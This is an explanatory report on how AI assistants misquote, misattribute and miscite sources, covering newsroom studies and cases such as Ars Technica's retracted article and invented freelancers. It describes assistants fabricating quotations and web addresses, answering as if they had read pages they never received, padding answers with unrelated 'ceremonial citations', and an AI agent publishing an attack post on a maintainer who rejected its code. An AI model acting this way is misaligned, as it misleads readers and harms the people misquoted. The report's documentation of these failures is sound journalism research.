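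On ten synthetic interviews kept back for testing, 15 of GPT-5.4's 32 quotations (46.9%) matched the transcript exactly. Ignoring punctuation raised the share to 59.4%, so about four in ten still differed in wording. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did about as badly, with 40.6%, or 59.4% without punctuation. Given the same loose request for the speaker's own words, DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 38 of 40 quotations exactly (95.0%), and Llama 4 Maverick copied 34 of 36.

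GPT-5.4's quotations matched the source 97.4% of the time in one test and 46.9% in the other. The explicit instruction to copy is the most likely reason, but Chen and Ou also used conversations in Traditional Chinese instead of English guidelines, and they had only 32 quotations from GPT-5.4 to count. When they trained a small model, Breeze-7B, on 582 examples of finished plans, the share of its quotations that matched the transcript rose from 25% to 81%, which is further evidence that accurate copying is partly learned.

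### Losing the speaker

A summary has to be shorter than its source, and attributions such as "the senator argued" or "according to the union" are easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without them. Cutting them makes a contested opinion look like a fact.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) call this attribution drift in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They observed it in a task modelled on investigative reporting, using 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents a user uploads and cites passages in them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to particular testimony in named court cases. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except with ChatGPT,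 which accepted no more than 100.

Of the 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM and 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini. The paper seems to have swapped the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini. It reports 6 faulty responses out of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 out of 10 for Gemini, but according to its own method, ChatGPT was the tool with only ten responses. Swapping the counts back keeps both rates at 40% and makes the paper's other figures consistent. Faulty responses contained an average of 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, so the corrected counts give 24 + 6 + 6 = 36 hallucinations. The paper puts five hallucinations in its most serious category and calls them 14% of the total, which matches 36. The printed counts would give a total of 31, of which five is 16%.

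Several of the hallucinations contained fabricated quotations, but the tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they added descriptions unsupported by the documents, such as the claim that an article was "written for a general audience", or left out who was speaking. One tool presented a senator's opinion at a hearing about the dangers of TikTok as undisputed. Others repeated the worries of people quoted in news articles without attributing them. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" without saying who held that view.

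The way many tools handle long documents can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT and NotebookLM search the uploaded files and pass only the most relevant passages to the model, so it may receive a passage that begins "she said" without the earlier paragraph that names the speaker. But Gemini had all the documents in its input and showed the same drift.

Hagar and colleagues recommend tools that must cite a passage for each claim, but NotebookLM's lower rate of faulty responses supports this only weakly. NotebookLM had two faulty responses out of 15 and Gemini had six, and chance could account for much of the difference. A single author also annotated every response. Deciding whether a summary overstates an opinion takes judgement, and a second annotator might have judged some responses differently. The researchers treat the rates as a rough guide.

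The broadcasters found the same error in answers about the news. In its first study, the BBC counted 23 cases in which an assistant presented a commentator's opinion as fact, or gave one side of a debate as the BBC's own account. For example, ChatGPT and Copilot cited the BBC when they described proposed limits on assisted dying as "strict". The word came from Kim Leadbeater, the MP who had proposed the law, and the answers left out the opponents the BBC had also quoted. In the BBC/EBU study, Copilot took a claim from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, and stated it as fact.

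In other answers, chatbots kept the quotation but attributed it to the wrong speaker. ChatGPT said that Volodymyr Zelensky had called a minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". The remark was by the Ukrainian minister Yulia Svyrydenko, and the article that ChatGPT cited named her as the speaker. Perplexity said that the report of Britain's Covid-19 inquiry had described the early response in Wales as "passive, slow and disjointed". A lawyer for bereaved families had said this at a hearing, so Perplexity presented one party's accusation as an official finding.

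### Citing the wrong page

Assistants that search the web usually supply links to their sources, but these can be wrong even when the quotation is right. In the BBC's first study, Perplexity quoted a police source on the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley. The words were not in the BBC article Perplexity cited, but they did appear in another BBC article it had not listed. An editor who followed the link would have concluded that the quotation was invented.

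The largest test of this failure worked in reverse, giving AI search tools an excerpt and asking for its source. For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight tools, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original among the first three results.

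The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. DeepSeek credited 115 of 200 excerpts to the wrong source. Some tools linked to copies of an article on sites such as Yahoo News, even when the original publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 got more answers right than their free counterparts, but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

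Grok 3 had 200 chances to give a correct link, and 154 times its link led to an error page. It often invented an address even when it had identified the right article. News sites build their web addresses to a pattern, from a date, a section and a few words of the headline, so a model can write a convincing address for a page that has never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK, which took part in the EBU study, worried that readers who followed such links on divisive subjects would think it had quietly deleted its coverage.

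The Tow Center's task was artificial, since few people paste in an excerpt and ask who published it. The broadcasters' questions were closer to ordinary use, and sourcing was also the most common problem there. BBC/EBU reported significant sourcing problems in 31% of all responses. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its responses.

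Gemini also tended to name sources in its prose that it had not used. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed its account to CBC News, but none of its five links led there. Journalists found such attributions, either wrong or impossible to verify, in 54% of Gemini's responses and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The researchers suspect that the prompt was partly responsible, because it asked for CBC sources where possible and Gemini may have responded by mentioning CBC without finding anything from it. A reporter who asks a chatbot for quotations from a particular newspaper could likewise get someone else's words attributed to that newspaper.

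Answers with many links can be poorly sourced too. Perplexity gave the Flemish broadcaster VRT nine links in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but used only three of them. The other six included an article about first-class train seats and one about a mumps outbreak in 2012. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look thoroughly researched without supporting the claims beside them.

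### Answering when the page never loaded

A page may not reach the model because it is behind a paywall, because the publisher blocks AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), or because the file is too large to upload. The model then has only the question, the address and perhaps an error message. The address often contains most of the headline, and a model can write a plausible story, including quotations, from a headline about a flood engineer. A good assistant would report that it could not open the page. If it answers anyway, it invents the quotations, and the reporter believes they come from the article.

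Shambaugh suspected that this was how the false quotations in Ars Technica arose, because his website blocks AI tools.

The CJR test comes closest to measuring this. Some of the 20 publishers blocked some tools' crawlers, and the researchers expected those tools to decline queries about those publishers. ChatGPT answered fewer questions about publishers that blocked it than other chatbots did, but overall it tended to give a wrong answer rather than none. It misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined. Copilot declined more queries than it answered, although none of the publishers blocked it. Therefore, neither a refusal nor an answer reliably showed whether the tool had reached the article.

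Blocking a crawler does not always keep the text from a model. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles whose publishers had blocked its crawler. The crawler may have bypassed the blocks, or Perplexity may have found the text quoted or republished elsewhere. A quotation from a republished copy is much better for a reporter than an invented one, but the reporter cannot tell from the answer which one it is.

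Refusals had become rare by mid-2025. The assistants in the BBC/EBU study refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. The report also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and found that chatbots left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard linked the change to web search. A tool that can search nearly always finds something, and it answers from that even if the page it needed is missing.

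An assistant can also mistake a lack of coverage for evidence and attribute a denial to an outlet that never made one. Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. GPB had published nothing on the subject. Perplexity found no mention of it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not given the salute.

Warnings about access were unreliable as well. Perplexity and ChatGPT produced messages for NRK that its content could not be opened, or that NRK had not covered a topic, and then listed NRK pages among their search results. A reporter's safest check is to open the page and look for the quoted words. Software can also search for them, but only if someone supplies the real page.

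### What newer models have changed

The studies of news assistants all tested products that AI companies have since replaced. The BBC used GPT-4o through ChatGPT in both of its rounds, and the Tow Center tested tools including Grok 2 and an early version of Grok 3. The studies' percentages apply to assistants from late 2024 to mid-2025, so the 94% for Grok 3 can't be treated as a fact about AI search today.

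Results improved even within that period. Among responses that BBC journalists assessed, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, and the share that confused fact and opinion fell from 12% to 3%. Gemini's accuracy improved most, with significant accuracy problems falling from 46% to 25% of its responses, but its sourcing stayed about the same. ChatGPT, which ran on the same model both times, did not become more accurate. The comparison is loose because the BBC assessed 362 responses in the first round and 237 in the second, and switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants.

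The EBU appears not to have repeated the study in 2026. In July of that year, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still reported the October 2025 figures. Other recent tests measure different things, including one by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results are encouraging about accuracy, but a chatbot that rejects a false story can still misquote the person who denied it. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get facts right and still fail on context and judgement,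 which is similar to what Hagar and colleagues found in reporting tasks a year earlier.

The Tow Center sees no progress on the citation problem it measured in 2025, according to the March 2026 CJR essay about Vandermeersch. The essay includes no new measurements, and a growing number of false citations in print could also come from more people using the tools.

Models have improved most clearly at copying. Zhang and colleagues recorded 100% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it is hard to argue that language models can't reproduce a sentence. Rewording now depends largely on the request and the choice of model, and a newsroom can control both. No comparable result exists for keeping track of who said what. The best newsroom evidence on that is still the 40 responses that Hagar and colleagues collected in the summer of 2025, and checking for verbatim matches would have missed most of the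 errors they found.

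## How invented quotations got into news stories

Most outlets that print a false quotation explain it in a few lines or not at all. Ars Technica's article about Scott Shambaugh is the best-documented case, because the reporter, the editor in chief and Shambaugh, who was misquoted, all gave public accounts of it within days.

### Ars Technica

Shambaugh, a Denver-area engineer, helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, as a volunteer. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which he identified as an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The account then published a post accusing him of "gatekeeping", and he described the incident on his blog. Ars Technica covered the incident on the afternoon of February 13, under the bylines of Benj Edwards,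 its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor.

The article linked to Shambaugh's blog and quoted sentences that were not on it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes one that began "As autonomous systems become more common" and predicted that people would find it harder to tell human intent from machine output. Another warned that AI agents can publish personalized narratives "at scale". Both are on topic but bland enough to fit almost any essay about AI. Shambaugh's own writing is more pointed. In his next post, he described one person with a hundred agents "posting defamatory rants on the open internet".

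Edwards explained what had happened two days later on the social network Bluesky, in a statement that Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* prints in full. He said he had been ill with Covid all week and was working from bed with a fever. He wanted to add material from Shambaugh's new blog post to a draft from Thursday, so he tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, that was meant to extract verbatim passages and list them for his outline. The tool refused. Edwards thought content restrictions were the reason, since the post described harassment, and he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words, which went into his outline notes. He then copied the paraphrases into the draft as quotations without checking them against the blog post.

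If this is right, Edwards first chose a tool to copy text, which was the correct task. He then used ChatGPT to explain a refusal, and its rewording got into the notes as a by-product. The reworded sentences apparently looked just like ones he had copied himself.

Because his site blocks AI tools, Shambaugh guessed instead that the authors had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotes, or for the whole article, and that it made up the quotes when it could not open the page. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* combines the two accounts, saying that Claude returned an error because of the block and ChatGPT then invented the quotes. This conflicts with Edwards's account, in which the tool refused because of the post's content and ChatGPT did receive the text, so the block would no longer have mattered.

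Edwards described rewording, while Shambaugh described invention without a source. Only Edwards has described the exchange from direct knowledge. Shambaugh called his own version a guess and published it before Edwards had commented. The refusal also has some support. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh reports that when he later asked several chatbots to research his case, their safety filters often cut the conversation short. Two readers suggested in the comments that people had caused this by filling the agent's code pages with a phrase that makes Claude refuse. That could explain what happened to Edwards only if his tool had followed links to those pages.

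On the other hand, a journalist in trouble over fabricated quotations has a reason to prefer the word "paraphrase". "The text" he pasted may also have left out some of the post. His account is still the more likely one, but nobody has published the ChatGPT conversation that could settle the question.

Either way, searching the blog post that the article linked to for a few of the quoted words would have exposed the problem in seconds. The post was only a couple of pages long, according to Aftermath. Orland, who shared the byline, did not catch the problem because, in Edwards's words, he "trusted me to provide accurate quotes". Evidently no editor compared the quotations with the post either.

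Ars Technica had not contacted Shambaugh, who had talked to several other reporters that week. An interview would have produced real quotations, but reporters can't depend on getting one. 404 Media wrote to him that Friday and got no reply, though the blog was publicly available.

### From complaint to dismissal

Shambaugh objected in a comment under the article, writing that none of the quotes attributed to him in its second half were accurate and that they did not exist at the linked source. Ars Technica removed the comments along with the article, but usefulposter, a user of the Hacker News forum, reposted his from an archived page. The archive saved that page at 4:17 p.m. New York time (21:17 UTC) on February 13, and the article had appeared that afternoon, so he must have commented within about four hours.

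Other readers noticed too. One, commenting on Shambaugh's blog, wondered whether he had edited his post after Ars Technica quoted it, which would have made genuine quotations look false. He had not, but any web page can change after it is quoted, and a reporter can rule this out by saving a copy of the page.

Accounts differ on when Ars Technica took the article down. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says two days after publication, while 404 Media says later the same Friday. The evidence favors Friday. The commenter on Shambaugh's blog copied a forum notice from that afternoon in which an Ars Technica staff member said they had pulled the story and hoped to explain on Monday. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* also describes a retraction notice from that Friday. TheWrap may have dated the removal from the fuller statement that replaced that notice.

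That statement came on Sunday, February 15, in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026). The editor in chief, Ken Fisher, acknowledged "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called them a serious failure of the site's standards. He added that a review of recent work had found no other problems. Edwards published his own account the same day and said management had told him not to comment before they did. He also wrote that when he realised what had happened, he asked his boss to pull the piece because he was too sick to fix it. He did not say whether he realised this before or after Shambaugh's comment.

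Aftermath objected to the deletion because news outlets normally correct an inaccurate story and leave it up. Shambaugh also asked Ars Technica to restore the full text and give the specific reason for the retraction. Some readers had already taken the phrase "did not meet our standards" to mean that the story about the AI agent was wrong. Deleting the article stopped the false quotations from spreading further from that page, but it also made it harder for readers to tell which sentences were false and cast doubt on the true parts.

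Even so, Shambaugh thought the affair showed that accountability had worked. Identifiable people had admitted the error and apologised, and the more than 1,300 comments under the statement showed that readers knew who to be unhappy with. He contrasted this with the AI agent that had attacked him, whose operator nobody had yet identified.

On February 27, the site's creative director, Aurich Lawson, closed the comment thread, announced that the review was complete and promised a public guide to the site's use of AI. By February 28, fifteen days after the article appeared, Edwards's staff page described him in the past tense. Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site had dismissed Edwards.

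Ars Technica already had a rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it was labelled and included for demonstration. Edwards seems to have believed he was following it, because he and Orland had written the article themselves. A rule about who writes the article is easy to break by accident if the writer thinks of AI output as research. The site has since barred staff from using AI to extract quotations.

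### Summaries printed as speech

Peter Vandermeersch's false quotations appeared in a series of posts. After stepping down as chief executive of Mediahuis Ireland in October 2025, he became a fellow of journalism and society at Mediahuis, the group that owns NRC, and wrote a Substack newsletter about journalism. He put reports into ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Gemini and worked from the summaries. According to Tobitt, the reports included an interview with the New York Times's top editor and Journalism 2050, a special issue that the Columbia Journalism Review published online.

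He attributed made-up quotations from that one issue to eight commentators, academics and journalists. According to CJR, none of the eight appeared anywhere in the project, although one of them, the essay's writer, cohosts a podcast of the same name. If so, a search for their names would have exposed the problem without any comparison of wording.

Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, found quotations he could not verify in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts, or 28%. In early March 2026 he told CJR and Columbia's Tow Center that he had found a write-up of the issue that he suspected of containing AI-generated errors. He had searched for its quotations elsewhere and not found them. NRC, the newspaper Vandermeersch used to edit, exposed him.

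A quotation that can't be verified may be real, because people say things at events that nobody records. That excuse is weak for quotations attributed to a published magazine issue, and CJR treats all 15 posts as containing fabricated quotes.

Vandermeersch also admitted that he had realised late in 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotes, and that he should have corrected them then but did not. His case is worse than Edwards's in one respect, because he left the quotes up for months despite direct evidence that his method produced false quotations. Edwards failed to check a single article while ill, and it was gone within hours. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from the fellowship, in which, by his own description, he had been exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms.

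A quotation in The New York Times also began as a summary. In April 2026 the newspaper quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader of Canada's opposition, on members of parliament who switch parties. It corrected the article on May 1, more than two weeks after publication. The editors' note said that an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

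| | Extract | Speech named in the article |
|---|---|---|
| False quotation | "If these turncoats have any shred of integrity left, they should resign their seats" | March |
| Real quotation that replaced it | "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out" | April |

The false version correctly shows Poilievre as hostile to members who change sides, and the real speech also attacks "dirty backroom Liberal deals". But he had not called anyone a turncoat. The false quotation has him demanding that the members resign at once and stand in by-elections, while in the real one he wants voters to have a way to remove them. A reader interested in whether Canada should have recall petitions would have been misled about his position.

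Such a quotation can get past a reporter who knows the subject because it sounds like something an angry opposition leader would say, comes with a date and an occasion, and fits his known views. None of this is evidence that he said it. A speech by a party leader usually leaves a recording or a transcript, and the reporter could have searched for the word "turncoats".

The Times handled the correction better than Ars Technica. It kept the article online, explained the error and replaced the quotation with a real one. But the replacement comes from a speech in a different month, so readers cannot tell whether Poilievre said anything similar in the March speech or whether the tool made up the occasion as well. The editors also did not explain what the reporter had asked the tool or what text, if any, it worked from.

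### Tools that never received the article

In May 2026, a journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise expert quotes from an earlier article in the newspaper's archive. The tool never received the article, but it produced a summary anyway, with invented experts and quotations. Chatbots can fail in the same way when asked about a web page that didn't load.

Berlingske removed a seven-paragraph section, corrected two quotes and suspended the journalist. Correcting a quote requires a real statement to check it against, so the article probably contained altered quotations as well as wholly invented ones. The newspaper's guidelines allowed AI for research and summaries but not for producing articles directly, and required a journalist to process whatever the tool returned. The editor in chief, Tom Jensen, concluded that the journalist had clearly followed neither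 rule.

The invented summary should have been easy to catch, because anyone who opened the earlier article would have seen that its experts did not match those in the new text. Checking the summary for style or plausibility would not have helped, since an invented summary can read just as well as a real one.

Another Danish newspaper, Politiken, had printed false facts rather than false quotations a year earlier. In May 2025, its fact box about an author wrongly credited him with prizes and books. Politiken had built a tool that makes fact boxes from its own archive, but editor in chief Amalie Kestler said someone had searched an open AI tool instead, which produced hallucinations. Nobody checked the result. The published correction was less clear, blaming the testing of new tools based on the archive. Readers would have concluded that the archive tool had failed, though by Kestler's account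 nobody had used it.

### Another critic's sentences

AI tools can also put someone's real words into an article without quotation marks or credit. In January 2026 the New York Times published a review by Alex Preston, a freelance critic, of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. A reader pointed out that the review's language and details resembled those of an earlier Guardian review by Christobel Kent. Preston told the Times that he had used an AI tool on his draft, that the tool had added material from the Guardian review, and that he had failed to notice and remove it.

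Shambaugh was credited with words he never wrote, but here the error was the reverse, because Kent's own words appeared under Preston's byline. A check of every quotation in the review would have found nothing wrong. Preston could have caught the problem by comparing his draft with the version the tool returned and asking where each new sentence came from. An editor who saw only the finished review would have needed plagiarism software or to remember Kent's words from the Guardian's books pages.

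The Times added a note to the review in March and stopped working with Preston. He said he had not used AI in his earlier reviews for the newspaper, and the editors found no problems in them.

### What the cases share

In each of these stories, the journalist could easily have checked the original text, whether it was a public blog, a magazine issue, a political speech, an archived article or a rival newspaper's review. They went wrong because they treated an AI tool's output as if it were the source or, in Preston's case, as if it were still their own draft.

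Experienced journalists have also published invented quotations. Edwards covered AI for a living, and Vandermeersch had edited a national newspaper. People who know that language models make things up can still miss a fabrication in a particular paragraph, especially one that fits what they expected to read. Ordinary editing does not reliably catch these errors, as Rosenbaum found with his book.

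The cases differ more in how the errors came to light and what happened next.

| Case | Who found the error | Time before the correction or exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | Shambaugh, and readers | Hours | Article removed, reporter dismissed |
| Vandermeersch's newsletter | An outside journalist | Months after he first noticed false quotes himself | Suspension from his fellowship |
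| New York Times, Poilievre | Unclear | More than two weeks | Quotation replaced, editors' note |
| Berlingske | Unclear | Unclear | Section removed, two quotes corrected, journalist suspended |
| New York Times, book review | A reader | About two months | Editors' note, end of the reviewer's work for the paper |

Outsiders found the error in three of the five cases, but only one of them was the person misquoted. Tobitt does not report who found it in the other two. The penalties were not proportional to the amount of false material. Edwards lost his job over one article, while Vandermeersch was suspended after 15 faulty posts and a decision not to correct two of them.

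Shambaugh was unusually well placed to complain. He had written the source a day or so earlier, he was following the coverage, and the article linked to his page. The experts quoted in Vandermeersch's newsletter had much less reason to see it, and the CJR essay suggests that its writer learned of her false quotation only because van den Bos contacted her. A politician who gives several speeches a week may not remember every line, and may not think an invented one in the right tone is worth a complaint.

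The subject of an article can sometimes reproduce its errors by asking a chatbot. In January 2025 the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar ran a list of the year's best Dutch books, and the novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss saw that it described the plot of his book wrongly. He asked ChatGPT what the book was about and got a similar answer. A match like this suggests AI use but doesn't prove it, and a mismatch would prove little, because a model can give a different answer each time. The magazine first admitted only to factual errors and republished the corrected list without answering his questions about AI. After the Dutch news organisation NOS asked, the magazine acknowledged that AI had written the article.

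Competitors can also expose a case. Isthmus, a local news organisation in Madison, Wisconsin, was the first to report on another journalist's story that became an AI controversy. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?*, the incident prompted Isthmus's editor to write an AI policy for her newsroom.

### The cases nobody finds

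Any list of such cases leaves out the false quotations that nobody noticed. Press Gazette's list and the AI Incident Database can include a case only after someone has recognised the error and made it public. Press Gazette asks readers to send in mistakes it has missed, and the database's entry on the Ars Technica case, *Incident 1392*, is based on five published reports and statements.

A false quotation is easier to find if the article links to its source, the speaker is alive and reads the outlet, or the wording is clearly out of character. If a newspaper with few readers prints a slightly sharper version of what a local official said at an unrecorded meeting, the error could stay uncorrected for good. Large, closely watched outlets therefore probably account for a larger share of the known cases than of all false quotations.

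A fluent false quotation contains no visible sign of the error, so a reader has to know the speaker or look up the source to catch it. Other AI mistakes are easier to spot. In July 2026 Bristol Live, a British regional news site, left a chatbot's message at the end of a Facebook post, including an offer to write more headlines, and users noticed it.

A systematic search can find many more problems than the first complaint identified. Van den Bos found problems in 15 posts, while Vandermeersch had privately noticed two. After critics found errors in one finance article that the technology site CNET had made with an AI tool, CNET checked all 77 such articles and issued corrections on 41. These were factual errors of varying seriousness, not false quotations, but CNET would not have found most of them by waiting for readers to report them. But Ars Technica found nothing further when it reviewed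 recent work, and neither did the Times when it checked Preston's earlier reviews.

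## Invented writers, invented experts and borrowed names

Edwards and Vandermeersch misquoted people because they trusted a tool, but other false attributions start with someone who means to deceive. An outsider may fool an editor with articles by a made-up freelancer, or a reporter with comments from a made-up expert. A publisher may also invent a writer, in which case only the readers are fooled. Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of the online Toronto magazine The Local, investigated a suspicious freelancer in 2025. In a later interview in the magazine, he called it "pretty reprehensible" for a publisher to choose to run such material, but found it scarier that someone could trick editors who would never choose to.

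### Freelancers who fooled editors

Magazines buy many of their articles from freelancers, who email a proposal called a pitch. The editor, who may never have met the writer, judges the idea and looks up the writer's earlier articles before commissioning the piece. A good pitch used to be decent evidence of ability because writing one took knowledge and effort. Now anyone can paste a magazine's call for pitches into a chatbot and get back a proposal that fits it.

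The best-known case began in April 2025, when Business Insider published two first-person essays by a "Margaux Blanchard", one about working from home as a parent and one about having a first child at 45. SFGate, a Californian news site, ran her feature on Disneyland superfans. In May the technology magazine Wired published her story about couples who marry in online worlds such as Minecraft. It quoted Jessica Hu, supposedly a 34-year-old Chicago officiant who specialised in such weddings. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, found no such officiant and could not trace most of the people named in Blanchard's other stories.

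Wired became suspicious of Blanchard only when it tried to pay her. Tobitt quotes the magazine's account in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. Blanchard had answered the editor's notes promptly, but she couldn't supply enough information for the payments system and insisted on PayPal or a check. An editor ran the story through two AI detectors, which estimate from the wording whether a language model wrote a text, and both rated it as probably human-written. After looking more closely at the details and receiving more emails from the writer, Wired concluded that the story was an AI fabrication. It had not had a proper fact-check or the reading by a senior editor that first-time contributors should generally get.

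Wired took the article down two weeks after publication, with a note that it did not meet editorial standards. Other editors could not learn from the note that the freelancer was fake, and Blanchard kept using her published work as a credential. One editor had asked her for samples and received two academic papers with her name pasted over the real authors' names. He did not reply, but he thought he might have been deceived if he had seen her bylines in well-known magazines.

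Jacob Furedi, who edits a reporting magazine called Dispatch, exposed her in August. She had offered him a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where people trained to investigate deaths. Furedi could find nothing online about the town, which does not exist. She replied that it avoided publicity and that she had based the story on public records requests and interviews. When he asked to see the requests, she ignored the question and proposed a fee of $670. Furedi alerted Press Gazette, which found at least six outlets that had published her. Business Insider deleted both essays within two and a half hours of Press Gazette's inquiry.

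Money is the likely motive, though the known sums are small. Naked Politics, a British site for young people, paid £75, and Business Insider reportedly pays $230 for a commission. Wired's fees for long reported stories start at about $2,500, but nobody has confirmed that Blanchard qualified for that rate or received anything from the magazine. Generating an article would be worth the time at such rates, even if interviewing real people might not be.

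Another editor turned Blanchard down and described a hypothetical interviewee to show what the magazine wanted. Blanchard replied that she now understood and would speak to that person. A language model could easily mistake the example for a real person. A careless human could too, but Blanchard's emails also repeated the editor's own phrases, which makes it more likely that a model wrote them.

Business Insider then looked for similar cases and removed 38 essays in total, Tobitt reports. The Washington Post counted 19 authors whose pages had disappeared. Editor in chief Jamie Heller told staff that the problem was the authors' "identity or veracity" and that no news articles were affected. First-person essays are easy to fake because the writer is often the only witness. An editor can phone an officiant in Chicago but has nobody except the writer to ask about how it feels to work from home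 with a child.

Hune-Brown's investigation started in September 2025, when he asked freelancers for stories about the privatisation of health care in Canada. According to The Local, a writer named Victoria Goldiee proposed one about "membership medicine", which patients pay for by subscription. Her pitch quoted Danielle Martin, a Toronto physician whom Goldiee claimed to have interviewed, though Martin had never heard of her. The magazine had decided to assign the story before Hune-Brown began to wonder why someone in Toronto wrote mainly for American and British outlets, and why she had done so many interviews with no promise of pay.

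Hune-Brown contacted people quoted in Goldiee's published work. The design magazine Dwell had printed her article about using the corners of a room, with quotes from ten leading designers and architects. One of them, Young Huh, denied speaking to Goldiee or giving the quote, and a representative of the architect Barbara Bestor also denied that Bestor had been interviewed. Goldiee's article on rural law firms in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland attributed a comment to Elaine Sutherland, an emerita law professor. Sutherland told Hune-Brown that the quotation did not come from her, but that it was "the sort of thing I might say".

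The journal's editor, Joshua King, said the quotes had raised no suspicion because they were what he would have expected those people to say. Sally Augustin, another of the people quoted in Dwell, could not remember talking to Goldiee but did not mind, because the words sounded exactly like hers. Neither an editor's instinct nor the reaction of the person quoted is a reliable test of whether a quote is real.

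Hune-Brown eventually got Goldiee on the phone. When he asked where in Toronto she lived, she named Bloor, one of the city's busiest shopping streets. She claimed her personal assistant had interviewed Martin. She hung up when he told her that the professor in the Scottish article denied speaking to her. The Guardian, Dwell, the Scottish journal and the non-profit Outrider removed articles. The Guardian's was a first-person essay about discovering underground music in England, and readers had praised it for its humanity.

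The proven falsehoods concern the people Goldiee quoted, and she may be a real person using her own name. Hune-Brown thinks she is one person who comes from Nigeria or lives there, where the $1,000 that Outrider pays for an article, or Dwell's minimum of 50 cents a word, would buy more than in New York. Some of her reporting was genuine. A publicist confirmed that she had interviewed the actor Nico Santos for Vogue Philippines.

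In April 2026, the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published a column about the gig economy by an invented author. Opinion editor Kevin Edwards had seen nothing unusual in the column, but he became suspicious when the author's invoice arrived under another name. The social media links in the author's emails were dead, and an AI tool had generated the portrait. Another editor had already recognised the same writer as fake before publishing anything. Edwards pulled three more columns he had planned to run because he noticed similar signs.

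The evidence of AI use is weaker than the evidence of deception in all these cases.

| Author | What is established | Evidence that a language model wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Margaux Blanchard | She pitched a town that does not exist, and quoted people nobody can trace | Wired and Index on Censorship both concluded that AI was responsible, but two detectors judged the Wired story human |
| Other Business Insider essayists | The site removed their essays over doubts about identity or truthfulness | Heller's memo did not mention AI |
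| Victoria Goldiee | People quoted in several articles deny speaking to her | Hune-Brown recognised the style, but King concluded only that the quotes were likely fabricated |
| Mississippi Free Press columnist | The name was false and the portrait AI-generated | The outlet states that AI wrote the column but has given no proof |

An editor can act on a fabricated source without determining whether AI was used. An invented officiant is just as false if a person made her up, as Stephen Glass did with his sources. AI matters mainly because it makes the fraud quick and lets one person attempt it at many publications. When one editor pointed out impossible claims in a 3,000-word draft by another suspicious writer, the writer sent a second version within about three hours.

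Payment exposed both Blanchard at Wired and the Mississippi columnist, because a writer with an invented biography still needs a real account to receive the fee. But most outlets pay after they publish. Editors who asked about the reporting caught false writers earlier. The Toronto magazine The Grind delayed an issue in June 2025 after its editors questioned a writer who had written about two local restaurants while outside Canada. The writer admitted that the people and places were "fictional composites". The editors strongly suspected AI in seven other commissioned articles, and some of those writers supplied fake phone numbers for their interviewees.

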